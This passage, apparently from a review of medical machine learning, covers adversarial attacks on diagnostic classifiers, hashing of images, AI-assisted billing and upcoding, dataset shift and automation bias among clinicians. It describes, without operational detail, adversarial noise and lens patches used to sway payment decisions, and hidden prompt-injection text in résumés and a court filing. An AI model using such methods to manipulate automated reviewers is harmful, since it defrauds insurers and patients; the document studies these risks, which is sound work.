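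A drug company might want to influence a clinical trial to get a drug approved. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cancer drug brings in as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval. If the FDA let an algorithm measure the trial's result, for instance by comparing tumour sizes in scans from before and after treatment, the company could add noise to the later scans. Outsiders might not notice the noise even if the company published the scans. Some researchers might also adjust a borderline result because they believed the drug would save lives.

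Insurers could also gain. In another of the 2018 scenarios, an insurer must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms that a patient has diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

### Why medicine may be easier to attack

Specialists often disagree about a diagnosis, so an attacker can avoid detection by altering only borderline images. If a reviewer can't be sure whether a mole is cancerous, the model's altered answer won't look wrong. Models are also likely to be most useful in these borderline cases.

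Medical images are unusually uniform because hospitals take them in set positions with set exposures. An attack on an X-ray classifier therefore doesn't have to work in changing light and from many angles, as an attack on a self-driving car does. Medical models are also often alike, which helps attacks transfer between them. Uniformity may help defenders too. Finlayson and colleagues suggested using it to design defences specific to medicine, and Ma and colleagues later found attacks on medical images unusually easy to detect.

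Hospitals are also slow to update their software. As recently as 2013, most American hospitals recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978, although its replacement had existed since 1990. Estimates suggested that switching could cost a major health centre $20 million and take up to 15 years. A hospital that learned of a weakness in a model might likewise be unable to fix it for a long time.

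### Whether to act early or wait

Finlayson and colleagues asked whether regulators should deal with adversarial attacks while medical AI was still new or wait. Their argument for waiting comes from the early internet, whose designers kept the network simple and left users to solve problems at its end points as they arose. They call this the procrastination principle, citing a book by their co-author Jonathan Zittrain. Early rules might make systems and procedures more resilient, but they might also guard against the wrong attackers and slow down useful work.

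The authors rejected a ban on vulnerable models. They thought these models could improve care for millions of people, and that adequate resistance to attack was a long way off because a defender has to stop every possible attack. A ban imposed in 2019 would probably still cover most image classifiers, which supports their judgment.

They proposed smaller steps instead, such as extending the federal rules for clinical laboratories to cover good practice against tampering. This would include storing a hash, or "fingerprint", of each image when the camera or scanner captures it.

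### What a stored hash catches

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Like the digital signatures proposed for CT scans, it reveals whether the file has changed, but it uses no secret key. The check has three steps:

1. The camera computes the hash at capture and sends it to secure storage.
2. An investigator later computes the hash of the image that the model received.
3. If the two strings differ, the file changed somewhere in between.

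A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed or why. Cropping or compressing the image also changes the hash, so a hospital would have to keep the original file for comparison. The hash must also be stored out of the attacker's reach, because anyone who can replace both the image and the hash can make them match. A digital signature addresses this weakness by requiring a secret key to create it.

| Manipulation | Would the hash reveal it? |
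|---|---|
| Noise added to a saved photograph | Yes |
| Tumour added to a stored scan | Yes |
| Patterned patch on the lens | No |
| Camera held at a chosen angle | No |
| Photograph of a different patient | No |
| Misleading words typed into the original note | No |

Checking the hash doesn't detect the patch because the patch is already in the picture when the camera computes the hash. Finlayson and colleagues had pointed out this limitation in 2018. It matters because the doctor who would profit from a false reading often takes the photograph. A person who looked at the photograph would probably see the patch, but if the insurer's system pays automatically, perhaps no one will look.

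### Attacks and workarounds

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that many of these "attacks" could be doctors correcting a bad decision. Such a workaround changes an input so that a model stops making a mistake, which is the opposite of what an adversarial example does. Researchers in a laboratory can tell the two apart because they know the correct label, but in a clinic the right answer is often unknown and the two can look identical.

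Workarounds are common wherever software makes decisions. Slee cites a study of welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' details so that an automated system's decisions came closer to what they thought the clients needed. Doctors do similar things with billing software. Slee argues that hashing would take away this discretion and reduce doctors to supervised data entry, while insurers could still refuse legitimate claims, knowing that many patients and doctors won't have time to appeal.

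The opioid case supports part of this objection. Whether the model's refusal is a mistake depends on whether the patient would misuse the drug, and nobody knows that when the doctor writes the prescription. Her certainty doesn't settle the question, because an overconfident doctor or one who sells prescriptions could type the same words, and no program could distinguish either from a careful, honest doctor by the text alone.

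Whatever the doctor's motive, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" gives the model no new facts. A doctor can correct a model by supplying facts it lacks, such as that other painkillers have failed, or can present those facts in an appeal to a human reviewer. If changing the wording works, it works just as well for a patient who really is at high risk, and other doctors can copy it. It might get the right result for one patient while weakening a check that protects others.

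Hashing would not stop the doctor in this example, because she types the phrase into the original record. Slee's concern about discretion applies when someone alters an image after capture, such as a doctor who is convinced that a classifier has missed a melanoma. Even then, an appeal would leave the original evidence intact.

Slee has a stronger point about insurers. The *Science* article mentions that insurers want to minimize payments, but its examples are mostly about doctors and drug companies. If regulators treat billing as a security problem in which the doctor is the attacker, they adopt the insurer's point of view. Slee also criticizes the procrastination principle for hiding costs. A hospital that buys a model before anyone has worked out how to supervise it will underestimate its cost, so the model will look cheaper than a doctor's diagnosis.

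### AI-assisted coding since 2019

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have publicly documented a case of someone using a perturbation, an adversarial patch or a hidden prompt to obtain a medical payment. But the use of AI to write and code the records that payment depends on has grown.

People often call three different activities "gaming the system." Lawful optimization means choosing, from several true descriptions of a patient, the one that pays best. Fraud involves a false statement, whether or not a computer reads it. A technical attack exploits a weakness in a model, as adversarial noise does. Most of the recent dispute is about where lawful optimization ends and fraud begins.

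One source of the dispute is the AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared changes in billing among physicians who adopted a scribe with changes among those who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (Medicare's measure of a doctor's work) a week, which would be worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers did not refuse their claims more often.

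The UCSF study found a 5.8% gain in billing and a 2.8% rise in visits, so about half of the extra billing may come from seeing more patients. The rest could come from more complete notes, additional services or upcoding, but the researchers could not tell which. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe.

More complete notes are a plausible explanation, because busy doctors often leave things out. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a cancer practice where diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with scribes, but stress that such a rise doesn't necessarily mean upcoding. Still, Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all privately agree that scribes raise billing.

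### The dispute over hospital bills

Hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each admission, set higher if the patient has certain additional diagnoses. Coding programs can search the whole record for these diagnoses. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and by about 4 points in the others. A gap of this size is to be expected, since the researchers picked the first group for its growth.

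Their evidence on childbirth is more informative. In hospitals where the diagnosis was growing fastest, the share of maternity admissions coded with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the remaining hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. The fast-growing group started at about half the rate of the others, so some of its growth could come from doctors recording diagnoses they had previously left out. Doctors also treat milder anaemia with iron, which the analysis didn't count.

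Catching up can't explain all of the increase. One insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of unjustified coding in the analysis. But the insurer had an interest in the outcome, it audited an extreme case, and the published account doesn't give the number of records checked.

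The evidence linking the rise to AI is weaker still, because Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals that used coding programs with hospitals that didn't. They note that the rise coincided with the spread of these programs, but also cite earlier research that found similar rises from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, before generative AI. They did not determine whether hospitals meant to overcharge.

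The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association nevertheless attributes large costs to AI. In March 2026, it estimated them at $2.3 billion over three years (HFMA, 2026). A second study in September found that more intensive coding than in 2023 had cost its insurers $942 million over the next two years. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the share of inpatient cases billed as complex rose from 37% to 40% between early 2023 and the end of 2025. These totals measure a change in coding and don't isolate the part that AI caused.

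Hospitals reject the accusation. Their trade body, the American Hospital Association, attributes the trend to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding rules and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). These are reasonable explanations for a gradual national rise, but they do not explain how one diagnosis became eight times as common in a single hospital system within two years. Companies that sell coding tools say they are correcting years of incomplete records (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026).

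Insurers have responded with automation of their own. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began in October 2025 to automatically pay many claims for complex visits one level lower than billed unless the records clearly supported the higher level. The hospital association says that some insurers make such cuts without reading the medical record and often reverse them on appeal. Dai and colleagues expect any gain from AI coding to shrink as insurers lower their rates, which would leave clinics that don't use it worse off than before.

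Much less is known about prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes it as another step where insurers might use AI. The opioid scenario is an example of prior authorization. No one seems to have measured how often doctors word their requests to satisfy a model.

### Fraud and technical attacks

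Healthcare fraud remains common, and most of it does not require attacking a model. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (2026) attributes the large majority of documented losses to providers and organized crime rather than patients. Familiar methods include stealing patients' identities and billing for services that nobody provided.

Insurers face accusations too. Private insurers that run Medicare plans receive more money for sicker members, so they can gain from adding diagnoses. The American Hospital Association, which has its own interest in the matter, points to Aetna's March 2026 settlement with the US Justice Department over alleged upcoding and to a lawsuit Massachusetts filed against UnitedHealthcare in May.

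Finlayson and colleagues predicted that software could search for the most profitable combination of codes. AI coding programs come closest to this, but as their sellers describe them, they look for diagnoses in a patient's record and don't probe an insurer's model for weaknesses.

Technical attacks have appeared in other fields where people expect software to judge them. Search Engine Journal describes a study of 196,682 real résumés in which about 1% contained hidden text meant to influence an automated screener. More than 90% of these hidden texts were blocks of keywords with no instructions. In Connecticut, a court sanctioned a plaintiff who had hidden instructions to AI in legal filings, although the court doesn't use AI, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). In *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media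 describes testing one of the filings on ChatGPT, which ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, said it had noticed and ignored the hidden text. Hiding text takes no mathematical skill, so it may well reach medical claims before adversarial noise does.

The lack of known attacks in medicine could mean that ordinary upcoding is easier and less risky, or that few insurers yet base payment on an image classifier. Attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because the effect of a small change to a borderline image looks like ordinary disagreement between specialists, and an insurer without a stored hash or the original file has nothing to compare the image with.

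## Missing context, uncertain labels and other harms without an attacker

A model can also harm patients when it works as intended and nobody has tampered with it. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* raised four concerns. Physicians may lose skills they leave to a machine. They may neglect anything about a patient that is missing from the data. The labels may not show how uncertain many diagnoses are. And many models are opaque, so neither physicians nor engineers can tell how they reach their answers.

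The article was a two-page opinion piece citing only eight works, and it drew several critical replies within months. Clinicians' loss of skill depends mainly on how they work with a model, but the problems of context, labels and opacity arise before they see its advice.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The article's main example comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died.

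The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method that produced readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, but those the researchers asked said the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate to 5.4%, compared with 11.3% for patients without asthma. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

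The rule described past patients correctly but would have been dangerous as a guide to whom to admit. From the data, a model could learn

P(death | pneumonia, asthma, usual care)

which is the probability of death for a pneumonia patient with asthma who gets the care such patients usually got. To decide on admission, a doctor needs

P(death | pneumonia, asthma, treatment at home)

The usual care was intensive, so the first number is low even though the second is high. A held-out test doesn't reveal the difference, because the patients with asthma in that data also received intensive care. Correcting the model by raising its predicted risk for patients with asthma would probably lower its test score.

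Whether the model is right depends on the decision it supports. Caruana points out that an insurer could properly use the uncorrected prediction, for example to estimate how many patients will survive and need further care.

Cabitza and colleagues wrote that the model could not include the information about intensive care. Raamana, in *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?*, calls this "simply wrong", because developers can encode anything that someone can write down. That is true, but the model still couldn't use the information as an input, because patients enter intensive care after the decision that the model is supposed to inform. Researchers could use it to separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment, but only if enough similar patients with asthma had received ordinary care. Withholding treatment at random to create such a group would usually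 be unethical.

### What a readable model can expose

The project's researchers knew how to correct the neural network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home. They instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

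Caruana and colleagues later used a type of model that is nearly as easy to inspect and more accurate. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from a few pairs of features:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + contributions from pairs

Each f is a curve a doctor can view on a graph. The score s becomes a probability through the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to at least 23%. Asthma lowered the score, and a doctor could set its contribution to zero or redraw it. The model's AUROC was about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate.

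The graphs also exposed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that their heart rate was normal or had not been measured.

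This kind of inspection works best when a model has few features and its mistake contradicts what doctors already know. A false pattern that sounds plausible might go unnoticed. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 features and examined its predictions for three patients rather than the whole model. *An Evaluation of the Doctor Interpretability of GA2Ms*, a study of this type of model, pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether doctors interpret the graphs correctly.

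In a reply to the original article, McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) objected that neural networks are not completely opaque. Some methods estimate how much each input affects a network's output, and in which direction. Such a method might well have revealed the asthma pattern, because asthma was a single, named input. These methods are less helpful for image classifiers, whose inputs are thousands of pixels with no individual medical meaning.

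A simple model can also be opaque for commercial reasons. Epic's first model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, was a form of logistic regression. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that researchers still complained that the model was opaque because it was proprietary.

### How disagreement between doctors limits a measured score

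Doctors often disagree about what they see, and Cabitza and colleagues stress that this sometimes happens because the evidence is ambiguous, not because one of them has made a mistake. A dataset with one label per case hides such disagreement, and a model's accuracy then measures only how often it agrees with those labels.

Suppose a doctor labels 1,000 images as cancer or not cancer and gets 100 wrong, but nobody knows which. A hospital then uses the labels to score three models.

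| Model | Real accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the doctor's | 95% | 86% |
| Repeats all of the doctor's mistakes and makes no others | 90% | 100% |

The model in the middle row agrees with the label when it and the doctor are both right or both wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The worst of the three models gets the best score. With these labels, a measured accuracy of 90% could mean a real accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. A model with that score differs from the labels on 100 images. If those are the 100 images the doctor got wrong, the model is perfect. If they are 100 others, the model is wrong about those and also repeats all the doctor's mistakes, for a total of 200 errors.

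Having more doctors label each image can reduce errors. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But all three may misread an ambiguous image in the same way, and in some cases there may be no correct answer.

As evidence, Cabitza and colleagues cited a study of tumour cells in blood, in which disagreement between observers made models less accurate. Raamana replied that this was true of only one of the two kinds of model in the study, and that the other performed well despite uncertain labels. The correction is fair for training, because a model can learn a good deal from partly wrong labels if the mistakes are random and tend to cancel out. But wrong labels in the test data still distort the score, however well the model has learned.

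Labels can also differ because researchers define the disease in different ways. When University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUROC of 0.63, lower than the company had claimed. One of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which the team considered imprecise, but that the company's analysis was not wrong (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

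Newer definitions of sepsis also have problems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would therefore count as not having it. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, making the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk but found no change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals introduced the model.

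### Chest X-rays that give away the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented one in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to detect signs of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

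The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861. The score was this high because roughly nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH. Within each hospital's own images, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUROC was 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other.

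The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital from the image. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence. Differences in equipment or image compression may leave traces across the whole image.

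The best evidence that the pneumonia model used such traces comes from an experiment that varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%.

| Rate of pneumonia in training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
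| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap between the hospitals grew, the model scored better on their images and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the improvement on the other hospitals' images is far too large to be chance.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

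Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain. A model that learned to rely on the drain might miss untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing it at another hospital might not expose this, because doctors there use drains too.

Models often perform worse at new hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. Shortcuts are only one possible cause. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that many of the abnormal X-rays a system missed after a hospital introduced it showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of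 its training images.

### Sepsis alerts in a pandemic

Dataset shift can also develop within one hospital as its patients and routines change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020. Before COVID-19, a fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Once many patients had fevers from the virus, the model began to raise false alarms. The letter groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, patients and behaviour. A hospital can cause it by updating its record software, merging with a rural clinic or responding to a new payment rule that makes one diagnosis more profitable.

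The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The researchers didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

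Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly before the pandemic, with an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan among patients admitted in 2018 and 2019. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Across several outside tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

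Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the original at all four.

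The results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital can't safely copy a threshold from elsewhere. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model also can't make reliable predictions for patients who meet the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and have no blood count yet. The study left out these patients, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

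It isn't always obvious which changes will harm a model's performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Introducing a more sensitive version of a heart test at two of the hospitals caused no detectable shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two common blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

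The Toronto researchers also built a monitor that compares the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, so it can raise a warning before anyone knows which patients died. Retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic. The researchers simulated all of this on past records, so it is less certain how well the method would work in a running hospital.

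### Whether machine learning is to blame

McDonald and colleagues agreed that Cabitza's concerns were justified but argued that they apply to many kinds of analysis and come from badly designed studies. Lasko, Walsh and Malin (2017), in *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support Systems*, similarly blamed misuse rather than the methods. The evidence on pneumonia and sepsis supports this view. Logistic regression, which statisticians used long before the current interest in machine learning, also associated asthma with lower risk, and it was the basis of Epic's first sepsis model. Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia project, also attributes the problem to the data.

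The replies are less convincing about images. A neural network can use features that nobody selected or even noticed, such as the make of the scanner, which a traditional risk score built from a dozen findings chosen by doctors can't pick up. Shortcuts are therefore easier for the network to learn and harder for people to find. Better study design is still the remedy, and Zech and colleagues exposed the shortcut by testing their model at a third institution.

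Licitra, Trama and Hosni (2017), in *Benefits and Risks of Machine Learning Decision Support System*, saw the unintended consequences as opportunities to improve the methods. Later developments largely support this view. Epic addressed some of the criticisms of its first model in its second, and researchers now have monitors for dataset shift and readable models that are about as accurate as opaque ones on some tasks.

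In a December 2017 reply to their critics, quoted in *JAMA follow-up* (2017), Cabitza and colleagues said they expected technical methods for interpreting opaque models to improve, but thought it more important to train physicians and change how hospitals manage these systems.

Cabitza later studied both validation and how people work with AI. *The importance of being external* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging an outside test by its size and by how closely its patients resemble those in the training data. A good score on very similar patients is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere. In *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023), Cabitza and colleagues had doctors read knee scans and heart tracings with AI support. Explanations of the AI's answers sometimes had no benefit or made the doctors less accurate.

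### Proof that patients do better

The standard proposed in the 2017 article was proof that a system improves outcomes that matter to patients, compared with usual care, and that patients and physicians are satisfied with it. Marco Huesch objected that this sets a higher bar for AI than for new drugs or devices. The comparison with drugs is doubtful, since drug makers normally have to run controlled trials, although these often measure outcomes such as tumour size rather than survival.

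Few studies of medical AI were designed to provide such proof. In *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues found that research had focused almost entirely on comparing computers with clinicians, and that little was known about how clinicians perform with a computer's help. In 2025, Subasri and colleagues wrote that the expected improvements in outcomes and costs had still not been realized.

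One exception is a randomized trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which a model read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. This is the kind of evidence Cabitza and colleagues asked for, although the result was only just statistically significant and needs repeating elsewhere.

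The evidence on sepsis models is mixed. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a prediction model. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else improved care at the same time. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a small randomized trial of Epic's first sepsis model in an emergency department, with alerts sent to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital.

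A model that scored poorly in several outside tests may therefore still have helped patients when staff were ready to act on its alerts. A model that scores well may also fail to help patients, so a better AUROC doesn't establish that the second version saves more lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure the second version's effect on deaths, and wrote in February 2026 that this still needed research.

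## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to catch a model's mistakes. The doctor can examine the patient, may know things missing from the record, and has the authority to ignore the model's advice. But this safeguard works only if doctors recognize wrong advice and are willing to overrule it.

### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* People with this bias may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem that the machine fails to flag, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Deskilling is losing a skill by leaving the task to a machine.

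To measure automation bias, researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and randomly assign them no advice, correct advice or wrong advice from a machine. The harm is how much less accurate doctors are with wrong advice than with no advice. This harm might disappear as soon as someone switches the machine off.

To measure deskilling, researchers have to switch it off. They need to know how well doctors work unaided before and after a period of using AI. They also need a comparison group that never used it, because patients and equipment change over time too:

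loss of skill = fall in unaided accuracy among AI users − fall among non-users

If accuracy fell from 80% to 74% among users and from 80% to 78% among non-users, AI would account for four of the six points.

*Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* cited two studies in its section on physicians' loss of skill. In one, 50 people read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. On difficult images, the marks lowered the sensitivity of the more discriminating readers by 14%. A reader might, for example, have assumed that an unmarked area was healthy. In the other, 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) read electrocardiograms, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the tracings came with wrong computer diagnoses.

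Both results are evidence of automation bias. They come from comparing readings with and without the computer's help, so they can't show whether anyone had lost a skill. The 14% figure also applies only to some of the readers and the harder images. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence of wider harm from such software, a population-scale study in which the AUROC was 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it.

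### Wrong suggestions in mammograms and chest X-rays

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

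| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with correct advice. Without advice, radiologists might have graded fewer than 80% of the images correctly.

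People may defer to human advisers as much as to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

Deferring to a model is often sensible. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right in 79% of cases. The doctor should defer in most disagreements, but needs a way to recognize the 21% in which the model is wrong.

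An explanation of the model's answer might help clinicians recognize wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 457 clinicians in 13 US states, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, with or without explanations (PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024)). Compared with the clinicians' unaided baseline, predictions from a normal model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023)).

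The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With the biased models, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This should have warned the clinicians, but it did little to restore their accuracy. A clinician still has to recognize that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

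### Language models that mostly help

In recent experiments, language models have often improved doctors' decisions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy, from 70.8% to 82.6%, among 46 physicians answering medical questions.

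In the second study, physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up a correct answer in about 35% of these cases.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how good a model must be to help. Suppose it makes its mistakes independently of the physician and is right in a share *a* of cases:

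gain = 0.292 × a × 0.643

loss = 0.708 × (1 − a) × 0.354

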